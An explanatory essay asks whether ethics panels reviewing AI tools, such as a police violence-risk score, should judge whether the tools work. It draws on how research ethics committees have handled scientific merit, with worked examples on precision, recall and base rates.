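# Should ethical review of AI systems also judge whether they work?

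## What is ethical review, and what does it mean for an AI system to work?

In an ethical review, a designated body judges whether a project is morally acceptable, either before the work starts or while it is under way. Hospitals and universities have long reviewed research on people this way. More recently, police forces, companies and public agencies have set up similar bodies to review their artificial intelligence (AI) and data projects. Reviewers of research have argued for decades over whether to judge only how a study treats its participants or also whether it is good science. Reviewers of AI face a similar dispute, because a system can protect privacy and treat different groups alike and still fail to do what its makers claim.

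Suppose a police force asks an ethics panel to review a tool that scores people on their risk of committing serious violence in the next two years. Officers plan to visit the people with the highest scores. The panel asks about privacy, race and what the officers will do during the visits. Then someone asks how often the scores are right. The force's analysts might provide the figures, or they might reply that accuracy is a matter for statisticians and that the panel is there to discuss ethics.

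The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes an algorithm that the English police force presented to the panel. It estimated how likely each person who had already committed or suffered stalking or harassment was to go on to commit, or fall victim to, a high-harm crime. Panel members worried that it might produce many false positives (people wrongly flagged) and false negatives (people wrongly passed over), and they asked the force to bring it back after more development. They evidently considered accuracy part of their job, though many reviewers, in research and in AI, would say it was not.

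### Who reviews what

A research ethics committee must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) and follows a federal regulation, the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the rule's wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). An IRB has at least five members. At least one must come from a scientific field, at least one from outside science, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. It can also halt a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains.

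The UK's committees for health and social care research have similar power over a project. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), from the Health Research Authority and the devolved governments, lets a study start only once a committee has given a "favourable opinion", and the committee may reconsider if it receives new information. The members are volunteers. The Health Research Authority's *REC member roles and designations* explains that each committee needs at least five members, including a chair and a lay member with no professional experience of health or social care.

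An ethics panel reviews AI or data projects for a police force, a company or a public agency, and can usually only advise. The West Midlands panel, formerly called the Data Ethics Committee, dates from 2019. Under West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), its members are typically two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, representatives of the force and of the elected Police and Crime Commissioner, and people from campaigning and crime-prevention groups. They can review a project three times: as a proposal, once the force has worked out how it would act on the findings, and once there are results. Each time they send written advice, which may be to approve, amend or reject the project. The chief constable must consider the advice and can go against it, but must ordinarily give reasons for doing so.

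*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel as the first specialist body of its kind in UK policing, with no budget or powers of its own. Marion Oswald had chaired the panel since it began, so this is partly an insider's account. Other public panels are similarly limited. The one that advises ecda, a data centre in Essex whose sponsors include the police and the county council, is "solely advisory". The national group described in the Home Office's *Police ethics advisory group* (2025) also gives only advice, and it leaves local projects to local committees unless the Home Office asks otherwise.

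Ethical review varies more among companies. Adobe and Sony have AI ethics committees. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a pattern in which such a committee reads a proposal and gives the project team feedback, sometimes without the expertise the case requires. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats who sits on a company's board and how binding its decisions are as open choices for the company.

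A police force's ethics committee may therefore have no member who can read a table of test results. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, 23 answered a survey in 2022, and 22 of those had an ethics committee. *A national advisory body for ethics in policing* (2024), by the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, reports that figure along with a comment from a representative of the National Police Chiefs' Council. The representative said these committees typically dealt with ethical dilemmas and lacked the technical expertise to advise on new technology or complex data. The West Midlands panel is unusual because it cannot hold a valid meeting without a data scientist present.

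The difference in power matters because a police tool will often reach only the weaker kind of body. The Common Rule does not count data work by or for a criminal justice agency as research if the work serves only criminal justice purposes authorised by law. The UK's health and social care committees do not have to consider audits, service evaluations or other work that isn't research. So a committee with a veto may never review the violence tool, which a force builds for its own use. In *Governance* (2025), the College of Policing tells forces in England and Wales not to deploy AI without some form of ethical scrutiny, and strongly encourages an independent committee where the risk to people's rights is high. The chief constable still makes the final decision.

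### Four senses of "works"

An AI system is valid if the evidence supports the claim that people make for it in the setting where they will use it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a valid system as one that "does what it purports to do". But "it works" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

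Saying that a system works can mean that what it measures is a good stand-in for what its users want to know, which is called construct validity. Nobody has a record of all the violence that people commit. A police force has records of arrests, so its analysts train the tool to predict arrests and then describe its output as a risk of violence. Coston and colleagues give the similar example of reoffending, where developers often train models on re-arrest. Police arrest people of some races more often than others even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model can look accurate at predicting re-arrest while being quite inaccurate at predicting crime.

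Developers can sometimes check a stand-in against another measure. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Its score predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which is only an indirect sign of harm. According to Coston and colleagues, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the score also identified children at higher risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay for injury, and concluded that removal was a reasonable stand-in for harm. This check supports the link better than assertion alone, though the second measure can have the same weaknesses as the first.

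"It works" can also mean that a model's predictions are accurate on new cases. A model may fit the records its builders had but do badly on people who aren't in those records, or in another city. A high score on the builders' own data is weak evidence of accuracy on new cases.

Another claim is that using the system improves results over the comparator, meaning the existing method or some other alternative. Officers already choose whom to visit using experience, intelligence reports or a simple points system. An accurate tool could still add nothing, either because officers already know the names at the top of its list or because visits do nothing to prevent violence. A mediocre tool might be worth having where the current method is worse. Testing the model alone is not enough to establish whether the tool improves results, so somebody has to compare what happens with it and without it.

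Finally, people may mean that the system keeps doing all this in daily use. Coston and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement, reliability, and point out that a system that was sound when its developers tested it can fail after a change in policy or in the population. People may also change their behaviour in response to the predictions. The violence tool could become unreliable through something as ordinary as a new way of recording assaults or a new team of officers who read the scores differently.

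### Precision, recall and the base rate

Most of the figures that reviewers see are about accurate prediction, and they are easy to misread. In an invented example based on the violence tool, a force runs it on 100,000 people in its records, of whom 1,000 will commit serious violence within two years. The base rate, which is how common the event is in the whole population considered, is therefore 1%. The tool flags 2,000 people, and 400 of them go on to commit serious violence.

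| | Commit serious violence | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 97,400 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the people flagged for whom the prediction comes true. Here it is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of all the actual cases that the tool flagged: 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. (Some writers, including Oswald and colleagues, call recall "sensitivity".)

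If the force had picked 2,000 names at random, it could expect about 20 of them to turn violent. The tool found 400, so a supplier could truthfully say it is twenty times better than chance. It is also wrong about four in every five people it flags, and it misses 600 of the 1,000 people the force most wanted to find.

A supplier could also truthfully call the tool 97.8% accurate. Statistical accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, and the tool is right about the 400 people it correctly flagged and the 97,400 it correctly left alone. But when an event is rare, a tool that flags nobody can score higher than one that finds some of the cases. Here, it would be right about 99,000 people and score 99%.

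Precision is low here mostly because violence is rare. Among the 99,000 people who will not commit serious violence, the tool wrongly flags only 1.6%. That is a small error rate, but it applies to a very large group, and the false alarms swamp the true ones. The relationship can be written as

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false alarm rate is that 1.6%. With a base rate of 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.004 and the bottom is 0.020, which gives 20%. Now suppose the force used the tool on a group in which 10% will commit serious violence, and suppose recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same (they might not). Precision would rise to about 73%. The same software would be mostly wrong about the people it flags in one setting and mostly right in the other, so a precision figure without its base rate tells a reviewer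 very little about what to expect locally.

The force could also flag fewer people. Suppose it visits only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 80 of them would go on to commit serious violence. Precision doubles to 40%, but recall falls to 8%, and the tool is still wrong about most of the people on the list. Someone has to choose the cutoff, and that choice trades needless visits to some people against missed warnings for others. The harm of a needless visit depends on what the officers do. An offer of help would burden the 1,600 people much less than a search of their homes.

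All of these calculations also assume that the police force knows who committed violence. If the 1,000 are instead people whom officers arrested for violence, the construct validity problem returns, because every number in the table is then about arrests rather than violence.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that the panel should judge validity itself. Members would ask for the table above, or notice that it was missing, and decide whether the evidence supported the force's claim. The West Midlands panel has understood its job this way. The West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee's *'A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation': Response to Consultation* (2023) lists "scientific validity" among the things the committee's terms of reference require it to advise on.

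Another view is that the panel should check that someone competent has judged whether the tool works. It would ask who tested the tool, on what data, and how independent they were of the supplier. It would withhold approval if nobody suitable had tested it, but it would not rework the figures itself. The UK's research ethics committees treat the quality of a study's science in roughly this way, leaving the judgment to the sponsor and expert reviewers.

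On a third view, the panel would leave validity alone. It would discuss how officers should treat the 2,000 people on the list and whether the force may use their records in this way, but not how many of them the tool had flagged by mistake. Its advice would be the same whether the tool's precision was 73%, 20% or unknown. Someone else might still test the tool. In June 2026 the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* described plans for PoliceAI, a national centre that will test, validate and benchmark tools for forces but will make no ethical judgement about whether a force should use them. Chief officers will still make that judgement.

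## Do research ethics committees judge scientific merit?

Research ethics committees have faced this choice for much longer than police panels have. Their dispute is about scientific merit, meaning whether a study's question is worth answering and its design can answer it. The main codes and regulations on research with people all require scientific merit but differ over who should judge it, and committees do not always keep to the role their rules give them.

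### What the rules require

In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, which became the Nuremberg Code. In its *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research Involving Human Subjects* (2002), the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which works with the World Health Organization, calls the Code the first international instrument on the ethics of medical research. Besides its well-known demand for consent, the Code sets several conditions on the science. An experiment should promise useful results that no other method could provide, build on animal studies and existing knowledge of the disease, and be carried out by scientifically qualified people. The judges left experimenters to apply these conditions themselves and did not provide for a review committee.

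The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and revised it in 1975 to say that researchers should send their plans to an independent body for comment and guidance. Under the current version, from 2024, a study must have a sound and rigorous design that is likely to produce reliable and valuable knowledge and avoid waste. Researchers must get a committee's approval before they start, and the committee's members must collectively have the training to evaluate the kinds of research they review. The WMA does not explicitly require the committee to approve the design's scientific merit, but it is hard to see how members could evaluate a protocol, which sets out a study's aims and methods, while ignoring the methods.

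CIOMS's 2002 guidelines more explicitly allowed a committee to review the science itself, arrange for someone else to do so, or verify that a competent body had already found the study sound. El-Dessouky, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2011) allowed for this choice in *Knowledge, Awareness, and Attitudes about Research Ethics among Dental Faculty*, which asked 125 dental academics in Egypt and Saudi Arabia what a research ethics committee does. The two universities surveyed had separate scientific committees, so the team marked an answer correct whether or not it included reviewing the scientific design. Even so, fewer than a third of the academics answered correctly.

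CIOMS gave committees a more direct duty in its next edition, *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016). Researchers, sponsors, committees and health authorities must all ensure that a study is scientifically sound and has enough social value to justify its risks. A well-designed study can fail this requirement if it adds too little to existing knowledge. If a scientific review comes first, the committee must still be able to consider the science and the ethics together. CIOMS accepts that a standard randomised trial may be impractical in an epidemic, but the alternative must still be valid. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016), a summary in the medical journal JAMA, lists this greater emphasis on scientific and social value first among the major changes.

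CIOMS and the WMA issue guidance, whereas IRBs in the United States must follow the Common Rule. Two of its conditions for approval concern the science. Procedures must be consistent with sound research design and must not expose people to unnecessary risk. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study can reasonably be expected to produce. To judge this, a board needs some view of whether the study will produce knowledge. A trial too small to detect the effect being studied may offer almost nothing to justify its risks.

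The phrase "scientific merit" does not appear in those conditions, and people read them differently. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) treats ensuring sufficient scientific merit as a cornerstone of an IRB's ethical duty under the regulations. *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) quotes a contrary view from two researchers, Robinson and Goodman, who wrote that questioning the need for a new trial is not an IRB's job and that IRBs are not equipped to do it. The two readings are partly compatible, because the conditions refer to sound design and the importance of the knowledge but do not tell IRBs to search the literature to check whether the question has already been answered.

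Under the Common Rule, a board also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board reviewing a study of what predicts re-arrest could therefore consider the risks to the people whose records the researchers use, but it should not consider the chance that a police force will later build a poor risk score on the findings.

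UK research ethics committees check that a study's science has been adequately reviewed, rather than reviewing it again themselves. Angell, Bryman and colleagues, in *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?*, quote the 2001 governance arrangements, under which additional scientific review was "not the task" of a committee. The committee had to satisfy itself that the existing review was adequate for the kind of study proposed. But committees were also meant to be "adequately reassured" about particular aspects of the design, which left each one to decide how much reassurance it needed. In 2005 a government advisory group tried to make the division clearer by recommending that committees deal with ethics rather than science. A 2011 revision of the arrangements told committees that they need not reconsider the quality of the science if they had credible assurance that the study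 had a sponsor and suitable peer review. UK committees still work on roughly that basis.

The European Union lets each member state decide whether its ethics committees judge the scientific merit of medicine trials. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires a trial to have a design that will generate reliable and robust data, and to pass both a scientific and an ethical review. Article 4 gives the ethical review to an ethics committee, but each country decides how much of the file that review covers. Part I of the assessment covers the expected benefits, the risks and the reliability of the data, and Part II covers consent, payment, recruitment, data protection and similar matters. A committee in one country can therefore question a trial's sample size while a committee in another, reviewing the same trial, looks only at recruitment and consent.

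When a trial runs in several countries, one country leads the assessment of Part I. In December 2025, as part of a planned Biotech Act, the European Commission proposed requiring that country to involve its ethics committee in assessing the "ethical aspects of Part I" (Council of the EU, *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act (Regulation)*, 2026). The German Medical Association welcomed the stronger role. *Biotech Act Proposal Joint Position Statement* (2026), from a European network of ethics committees, a European doctors' organisation and CIOMS, broadly welcomed the proposal but insisted that committees and their staff need the resources to do the work. The Council of the EU (2026) scheduled talks on the amendments for July 2026. Under the new wording, somebody would still have to decide which aspects of a trial's design count as ethical.

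### What UK committees wrote to researchers

Angell's team also studied what committees did under the 2001 arrangements. They read 141 letters that UK committees sent to researchers between March 2004 and July 2006, after a first review of each application. Each letter either refused the application or gave a provisional opinion, which required the researchers to answer questions or make changes before the final decision. The team recorded whether each letter raised a scientific issue, such as sample size, choice of methods or statistical analysis.

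| What happened to the application | Letters | Letters raising scientific issues |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at first review | 23 | 23 (100%) |
| Provisional opinion, later refused | 26 | 24 (92%) |
| Provisional opinion, later approved | 85 | 51 (60%) |
| Provisional opinion, no final decision known | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Total | 141 | 104 (74%) |

The total of 74% is too high as an estimate for committee letters in general, because the team deliberately oversampled refusals, which are uncommon, to have enough to analyse. At the time, committees refused about 8% of applications at first review and gave provisional opinions on about 64%, so refusals made up roughly one in nine of the letters eligible for the sample. In the sample they make up one in six. The team then added every application it could find that had received a provisional opinion and later failed. Nearly all the refused applications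 had drawn scientific criticism, so the extra refusals raised the total. With the ordinary mix of decisions it would probably be nearer two-thirds, and presumably lower still if the sample included the 15% or so of applications that committees approved outright.

The sample can't show how often committees refuse research, either, because the team deliberately chose many studies that had failed to win approval. In the sample, 48% of the studies of treatments and other interventions whose outcome was known eventually won approval, compared with 79% of the studies that used qualitative methods such as interviews.

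Research ethics committees raised scientific issues in 47 of the 49 applications that they eventually refused, and in 60% of those that they later approved. Angell and colleagues take this as some evidence that scientific problems were decisive, though they call any numerical analysis of their sample tentative. Alternatively, committees may list every fault they can find once they have decided to refuse, or researchers who design a study badly may tend to explain it badly to participants too, and be refused for that. The team read only the committees' letters, so they could not tell whether the criticisms were right.

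Some of the criticisms were about basic study design. One committee objected that a study had a statistical power of only 45% and questioned the purpose of doing it. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, so this study was more likely to miss the effect than to find it. Another committee refused a trial of a cream because patients on the placebo would go without a proven treatment and the trial would not answer its research question. Seventeen letters proposed a different study design, such as adding a control group.

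Not all of the 104 letters show committees straying into science. The most common subject was the sample, which came up in 68 of them, and the most frequent complaint about samples was about who could join the study. One committee feared that the criteria would not keep out people at risk of a severe reaction. The researchers classed this as a scientific issue, but most people would call it an ordinary ethical concern. Other letters dealt with points on which scientists often disagree, such as how to construct a questionnaire. The 74% therefore depends partly on where the researchers drew the line between science and ethics, and they doubt that anyone can draw it cleanly in practice.

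The letters also show why committees found it hard to rely on somebody else's review. In sixteen of them, committees complained about the peer review, for example because it was missing or inadequate. In one case the researchers had reported both an internal and an independent external review, but the committee still asked for another from someone with the relevant expertise. Researchers had to state on the application form what kind of review the study had received, but they did not have to attach the reviewers' reports. Under the 2001 arrangements, committees were therefore expected to satisfy themselves about reviews that they often could not read.

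Committee members may judge the science even when it has already had a strong review. Humphreys, Thomas and Martin, in *Science review in research ethics committees*, interviewed 20 people from the UK's independent Phase I committees, which review early trials of drugs in people. Members thought it was their job to examine and approve the science, although a more competent body had already done so and was sometimes legally responsible for it. Humphreys and colleagues call this "double jeopardy" for the researcher. Twenty interviews from one specialised kind of committee cannot show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that the criticisms in Angell's letters were not just a response to poor paperwork.

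### Whether the study is needed

Committees seem to pay less attention to the other half of scientific merit, whether the question is worth asking. Angell and colleagues found only four letters in which a committee asked why the researchers were doing the study, and three in which it questioned whether the study would produce meaningful results.

Many trials repeat settled work, which suggests that ethics committees let unnecessary studies through. Kim and Hasford collected studies of this problem. In one, Fergusson and colleagues (2005) looked at 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces the need for blood transfusion around surgery. The combined results had settled that it worked by the twelfth trial, published in 1992. Researchers kept running trials for another ten years, and on average their reports cited only a fifth of the relevant earlier ones. Trials of that period would normally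 have needed a committee's approval, though Fergusson and colleagues did not examine what the committees had asked.

A committee can notice such repetition only if someone shows it the earlier evidence. In 1997 the Danish national committee reportedly began to require a full systematic review, a thorough search and assessment of all the existing studies, before it would approve a new one. That requirement has since disappeared, and Danish law now requires only that a project should lead to new knowledge or investigate existing knowledge. The EU regulation has a similar gap. Assessors must consider a trial's relevance and the current state of scientific knowledge, but the sponsor has to supply only references and summaries of earlier trials. The text does not oblige committees to demand proof that the question is still open, but Kim and Hasford argue that they could interpret it as requiring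 this.

### What US boards have to work with

Evidence from the United States comes mostly from interviews and from the boards' own documents. Shum and colleagues report that some IRB members whom Robert Klitzman interviewed for *The Ethics Police?* (2015) admitted ignoring the duty to assess scientific merit. Members interviewed for *Ensuring the Scientific Value and Feasibility of Clinical Trials* (Morrell, Gelinas and colleagues, 2023) instead said that they thought scientific merit mattered but did not feel qualified to judge it. Such interviews are good for finding out members' reasons, but they can't establish how many members would give each one.

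Shum's team asked whether boards that took the duty seriously had any instructions to follow. They gathered the procedures, checklists and protocol templates of 35 non-profit institutions, which together accounted for about 40% of the submissions from US boards in a federal database between 2018 and 2021. They searched the documents for words connected with 15 aspects of a trial's scientific merit, and two reviewers checked the results. An institution got one point for each aspect its documents mentioned at all, and half a point where the reviewers disagreed.

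Nearly every institution's documents mentioned the reasons for testing a treatment and the risks of doing so (33 of the 35 in each case). Only 22 mentioned randomisation, which means using chance to decide which treatment each patient gets. Bias reduction, such as not telling patients and doctors who is receiving the drug, scored 53%. The lowest score, 10%, was for controlling for confounders, which are other differences between the groups, such as age or how ill the patients are, that could produce the result by themselves.

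The scoring was lenient. A manual scored for study design if it contained the word "design" or "procedure", and it could mention "blind" without explaining how to judge whether a trial's blinding was adequate. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on boards' written guidance. The 10% may look a little worse than it is, because randomisation tends to even out confounders, so a manual that covers randomisation partly addresses them. A board's members may also know far more than its manual contains. Still, the manuals gave the least guidance on the technical points where a member without statistical training would most need help.

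Many members of US boards, then, feel unable to carry out a duty that their manuals barely explain. UK committees often raised scientific points even though their rules discouraged a second review, and the points raised probably depended on who attended the meeting. There is little outside checking to expose these differences. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two federal regulators inspect relatively few boards. It recommended that the regulators work out how to measure whether a board's review protects research participants.

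## Should research ethics committees judge scientific merit?

Committees differ so much in practice partly because writers on research ethics disagree about what committees should do. Some think a committee cannot do its job without assessing the science. Others would leave that assessment to scientists, or let volunteers decide for themselves which studies are worth the risk.

### Risks taken for nothing

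The main argument for judging the science has several steps:

1. Research exposes some people to risk, or at least to inconvenience, mainly for the benefit of others.
2. The knowledge that the research produces is what justifies doing this.
3. A study that cannot answer its question produces no such knowledge.
4. The risks of such a study therefore have no justification.
5. A research ethics committee should not approve a study whose risks have no justification.
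6. So a committee has to find out whether a study can answer its question.

The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1987), in *Scientific value and validity as ethical requirements for research*, treated both parts of scientific merit, value and validity, as matters of ethics. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, put them first on a list of seven requirements for clinical research. They justify each on the grounds that resources are limited and that researchers exploit people by putting them at risk with no prospect of useful knowledge.

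A study can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Emanuel and colleagues discuss trials that compared new anti-nausea drugs with a placebo in cancer patients having chemotherapy. Such a trial could answer its question well, but doctors already had drugs that worked, if imperfectly, so they needed to know whether the new drugs were better than the existing ones.

The argument is weaker for some studies than for others. Patients in a drug trial may get closer care and a treatment that turns out to work, even if the trial's data are useless. They have less reason to feel exploited, so the objection to such a trial depends more on the resources it wastes. A badly designed questionnaire may take only twenty minutes of each person's time, which is a minor fault.

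Most poor studies produce a little knowledge. A trial too small to settle its question might still be useful if someone later combined its results with those of other trials. Emanuel and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that the ethics of a study cannot depend on research that nobody has yet planned. That seems right for a small trial on its own, but less so when several teams have agreed in advance to pool their results.

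A separate argument concerns consent. People usually volunteer because they think they are helping to find something out. Members of a research ethics panel at Bournemouth University argue that consent cannot be truly informed if the study cannot deliver what it promises. On this view, such a study wrongs its participants even if it does them no harm.

Volunteers often join studies whose results are of no meaningful use to patients, clinicians, researchers or policymakers. Deborah Zarin, Steven Goodman and Jonathan Kimmelman wrote about these "uninformative trials" in 2019, and the Global Health Network's *Why is DAC Needed?* credits them with the term and with a list of 12 warning signs. *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice* (2022), by Hutchinson, Moyer, Zarin, Kimmelman and colleagues, estimated how common these trials are. The team followed 125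 randomised trials in heart disease, diabetes and lung cancer that began in 2009 or 2010. They checked in turn whether each trial recruited enough patients and finished on time, reported its results, was cited in a guideline or similar document, and had a low risk of bias.

Only 33 of the 125 trials (26%) passed all four checks. These trials tended to be larger and included two-thirds of the patients. The other trials, each with at least one serious shortcoming, included about 64,000 people. Committees could not have foreseen all the failures. Some trials, for example, lost their relevance when medical practice changed. A trial can also influence doctors without passing every check. But of the 63 trials that reached the check for bias, 30 failed it. One of the most common reasons was that patients and staff knew who was receiving which treatment, which a reviewer can usually see in the protocol.

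### Dawson and Yentis's two claims

Even if someone should stop such studies, it might be a funder or a panel of scientists rather than an ethics committee. Dawson and Yentis (2007), in *Contesting the science/ethics distinction in the review of clinical research*, argued that the distinction between science and ethics is incoherent, and that committees themselves have a duty to consider a study's science. UK policy at the time expected committees to accept the science as presented to them. Angus Dawson, a philosopher, was a lay member of one committee, and Steve Yentis, an anaesthetist, chaired another.

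One example is a trial in the *British Medical Journal* that found a mechanical device more effective against head lice than medicated shampoo. An editorial in the journal criticised how the researchers randomised patients and objected that they used only one dose of shampoo, contrary to the usual recommendations. If the editorial was right, the trial may have given the device an unfair advantage.

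Dawson and Yentis describe four harms that a flawed study can cause. Participants face side effects and inconvenience, and may miss out on standard care. Future patients may get the worse treatment because doctors believe the result. Poor studies damage the goodwill researchers need to recruit for better ones. The money could also have paid for something more useful.

Dawson and Yentis then imagine a committee that receives the proposal with a favourable scientific review and spots the problems the editorial described. Under the policy of the time, the committee could not refuse the proposal on those grounds. Dawson and Yentis think it must, because its job is to weigh harms against benefits and the flaws change both.

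Dawson and Yentis go too far in calling the distinction between science and ethics "incoherent". They show that decisions about method have ethical consequences, but this means only that scientific and ethical questions are connected, and people can still tell them apart. Whether one dose of shampoo is enough to treat lice is a scientific question, while whether researchers may give patients less than the recommended treatment is an ethical question about what they owe to patients. Dawson and Yentis rely on this distinction themselves when they say they lack the expertise to judge whether the editorial's criticisms have merit, but confidently explain what would follow ethically if the criticisms were right.

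Research ethics committees have a duty to consider a study's science even if scientific and ethical review can be coherently separated. A committee must weigh the study's benefits, which depend on whether its results will be sound, so it needs a reliable view of the science. Similarly, a judge can need a pathologist's evidence even though pathology is not part of the law.

But dropping the claim changes what the duty requires. A separate scientific review makes sense only if science can be separated from ethics. If it can, a committee may rely on someone else's judgment of the science, provided that judgment is good. To show that members must look at the science themselves, Dawson and Yentis therefore need a further premise about the quality of other reviews. They argue that some reviews were no more than approval by colleagues, and that researchers often chose their own reviewers, who might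 share their blind spots. Dawson and Yentis still want committees to get expert opinion, but they think members should be free to question researchers about methods and refuse approval until they get satisfactory answers, whatever the experts have said.

Treating scientific questions as outside ethics can have serious results. In 2020 Swedish prosecutors charged the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, who had transplanted artificial and donor windpipes using stem cell technology, with aggravated assault. De Block, Delaere and Hens (2022), in *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter*, criticise the ethics council of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm for dismissing questions about the concepts behind this work as irrelevant to research ethics. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the council made a mistake, even if its position was coherent.

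### Do committees know enough, and has someone already checked?

Many critics say that committee members lack the expertise to judge science. In *IRBS: Ethics, Yes-Epistemology, No*, the psychologist Furedy (2002) drew on his own studies of conditioning in the 1960s, in which he gave electric shocks to several hundred people. He thought an IRB could have judged whether his strongest shock was acceptable, but not his design, which even some of the expert referees of his papers misunderstood. He would leave the design to grant committees and journal editors. He limited the point to basic psychological research and conceded that drug trials might be different.

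Furedy's example suggests that ethics and scientific merit are harder to separate than he allows. He wanted ethical checks because researchers may be tempted to use excessive shocks to increase a study's statistical power. To decide whether to allow the strongest shock, a committee must ask whether a weaker one would show the effect, which is a question about design. Journal editors cannot protect participants, because they see a study only after it has been run. Grant committees see proposals in time, but many studies, especially students' projects, have no grant.

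The UK's "Shared Ethical Debate" exercises, in which several committees review the same project and officials compare the minutes, provide better evidence for the objection. Trace and Kolstoe, in *Reviewing code consistency is important*, report that the committees' decisions have become more consistent but their reasons still vary widely. A researcher who receives a scientific criticism therefore can't be sure that another committee would have made it. They accept that members often rely on a general "feel" for a project, but still want committees to judge methods, because some proposals come from clinicians with no research experience or students with little support, and nobody else would stop the bad ones. They suggest professional committees as a remedy.

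Lack of expertise is an odd reason to approve a study. Members who can't tell whether a trial will produce knowledge can't tell whether that knowledge justifies the risks, so they need to find someone who can before they approve it. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at the US health provider Emplify Health-Gundersen, says his board's procedures require it to find a suitable reviewer when a protocol is beyond its members' expertise. The board also invites researchers to its meetings to correct misunderstandings. Harter thinks most inconsistency between boards probably comes from members who believe they can review a protocol when they can't. The meetings take longer, though, and a board with many more protocols would struggle to do the same.

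Critics of duplicate review argue that competent people have already approved the science, so a second review delays the work and puts the researcher in the "double jeopardy" that Humphreys and colleagues described. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) makes the newest version of this argument and proposes ten principles for IRBs, called the Mudd Code. One would bar boards from re-evaluating science that suitable peers have already reviewed, and another would require all reviews to be quick, with three weeks as a guide.

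Their evidence is mostly their own experience. One of the four, Peggy Mason, wanted to test the nerves of students whom lightning had struck on a hiking trip. The students were on campus only briefly, and her IRB's approval never came. Cases like this show that delay can prevent a study. But most of the cases concern slowness, paperwork and consent, and none they describe in detail involves a board rejecting a design that peers had approved.

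The principle also applies only when peers have reviewed the science. Michael Wilkes, one of Shum's co-authors, told Kusterbeck that often nobody examines the science behind a proposed trial. A study of boards' manuals can't confirm his claim, but Hutchinson's results suggest that existing checks let many weak trials through. Morris and colleagues would accept review by a journal as well as by a grant committee, but a journal's review usually comes too late.

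Some US institutions deal with both objections by having a scientific review committee assess a protocol before the IRB does. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* (2020) describes how institutions with a particular kind of federal research award began to do this. *How To Limit Uninformative Trials* (2023), by Bierer, Gelinas and colleagues, presents 35 recommendations on the subject, which a working group agreed on through a structured consensus process. One research unit described in *A maturity model for the scientific review of clinical trial designs* (2024) makes its review panel responsible for a protocol's scientific merit and its IRB responsible for ethics and safety.

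This arrangement leaves the judgment to people competent to make it, and researchers have to defend their design only once. It works only if the IRB sees the scientific reviewers' conclusions and can act on them. Otherwise the board is in the same position as the UK committees that had to satisfy themselves about reviews they could not read.

### Ethics creep, and adults who accept the risk

Another worry is that committees keep extending their power. Haggerty, a sociologist who sat on a Canadian research ethics board, wrote in *Ethics Creep* (2004) that ethics regulation was spreading to new activities and institutions and becoming more intense where it already applied. He compared researchers with journalists, who could gather the same information under quite different rules. He also warned that following the rules was increasingly different from acting ethically.

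Morris and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests one explanation. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as an IRB and review invented proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell, the reviewers kept flagging about as many, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical. A committee that rarely sees a dangerous study might similarly treat a debatable questionnaire as a serious problem.

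Neither piece of evidence is directly about scientific merit. Haggerty's examples concern the scope of applications, the definition of harm, consent and anonymity. Defenders of committees can reply that sound science has been a condition of ethical research since the Nuremberg Code, though the Code gave committees no part in judging it. Waltz, Fisher and Walker (2023), who interviewed 45 people with experience of overseeing research on humans or animals, called their paper *Mission creep or mission lapse?*, and the answer depends on what one thinks the mission was. Mission creep is a more serious worry when committees ask for improvements, because members can always suggest another.

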